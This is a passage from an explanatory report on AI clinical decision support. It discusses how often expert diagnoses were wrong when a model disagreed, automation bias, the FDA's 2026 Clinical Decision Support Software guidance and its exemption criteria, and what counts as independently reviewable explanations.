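The expert was wrong in 28 of the 42 cases (67%) where the model disagreed, and in 10 of the 158 (6%) where it agreed. Disagreement was therefore a strong sign that a diagnosis needed review, but it didn't establish the right diagnosis, because the model's alternative could also be wrong. If a hospital sent those 42 cases to a second specialist, it would review about a fifth of all cases and catch 28 of the 38 errors, provided the second specialist diagnosed them correctly.

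The model doesn't have to state its confidence for this kind of warning to work, but the expert has to make a diagnosis before seeing the model's. An expert who sees the model's answer first may adopt it, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* raises a similar concern about showing AI results to radiologists directly. It also notes that senior radiologists may prioritise their own judgement, so even a useful warning may have little effect on them.

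### What US regulators ask of decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. It replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency issued the guidance without asking for public comment and that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

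Software has to meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyze medical images or certain signals, which rules out a system like IDx-DR. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* lists the other three: the software must display or analyze medical information, support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations. The last criterion is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software when making decisions about a patient.

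A statement like "Alzheimer-type decline, 73% confident" does little to meet that requirement or the AI Act's oversight rules, because the doctor can't check a percentage against the patient's record.

According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software should give the professional relevant information about the patient and other "knowns" and "unknowns". For the same patient, the model's output could include that gradual decline and poor recall suggest Alzheimer-type decline, that low mood and poor sleep suggest depression, and that nobody has interviewed a relative. The doctor can check each of these statements and then interview a relative.

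The FDA criterion concerns whether a doctor can judge the recommendation for herself, whereas the US rules on credit refusals concern whether the stated factors produced the decision. A doctor could still use sound medical grounds that a model lists to reach a good decision, even if those grounds did not lead to the model's answer. The hospital would need to test separately for hidden influences on that answer.

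Independent review also takes time. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, a professional may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation if the software is for time-critical decisions. Such software may therefore fail the last criterion and have to meet the rules for medical devices, however well its recommendations are explained. The FDA has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. It is fairly clear that a warning of a possible stroke involves a time-critical decision, but less clear that advice to a doctor during a 15-minute appointment does.
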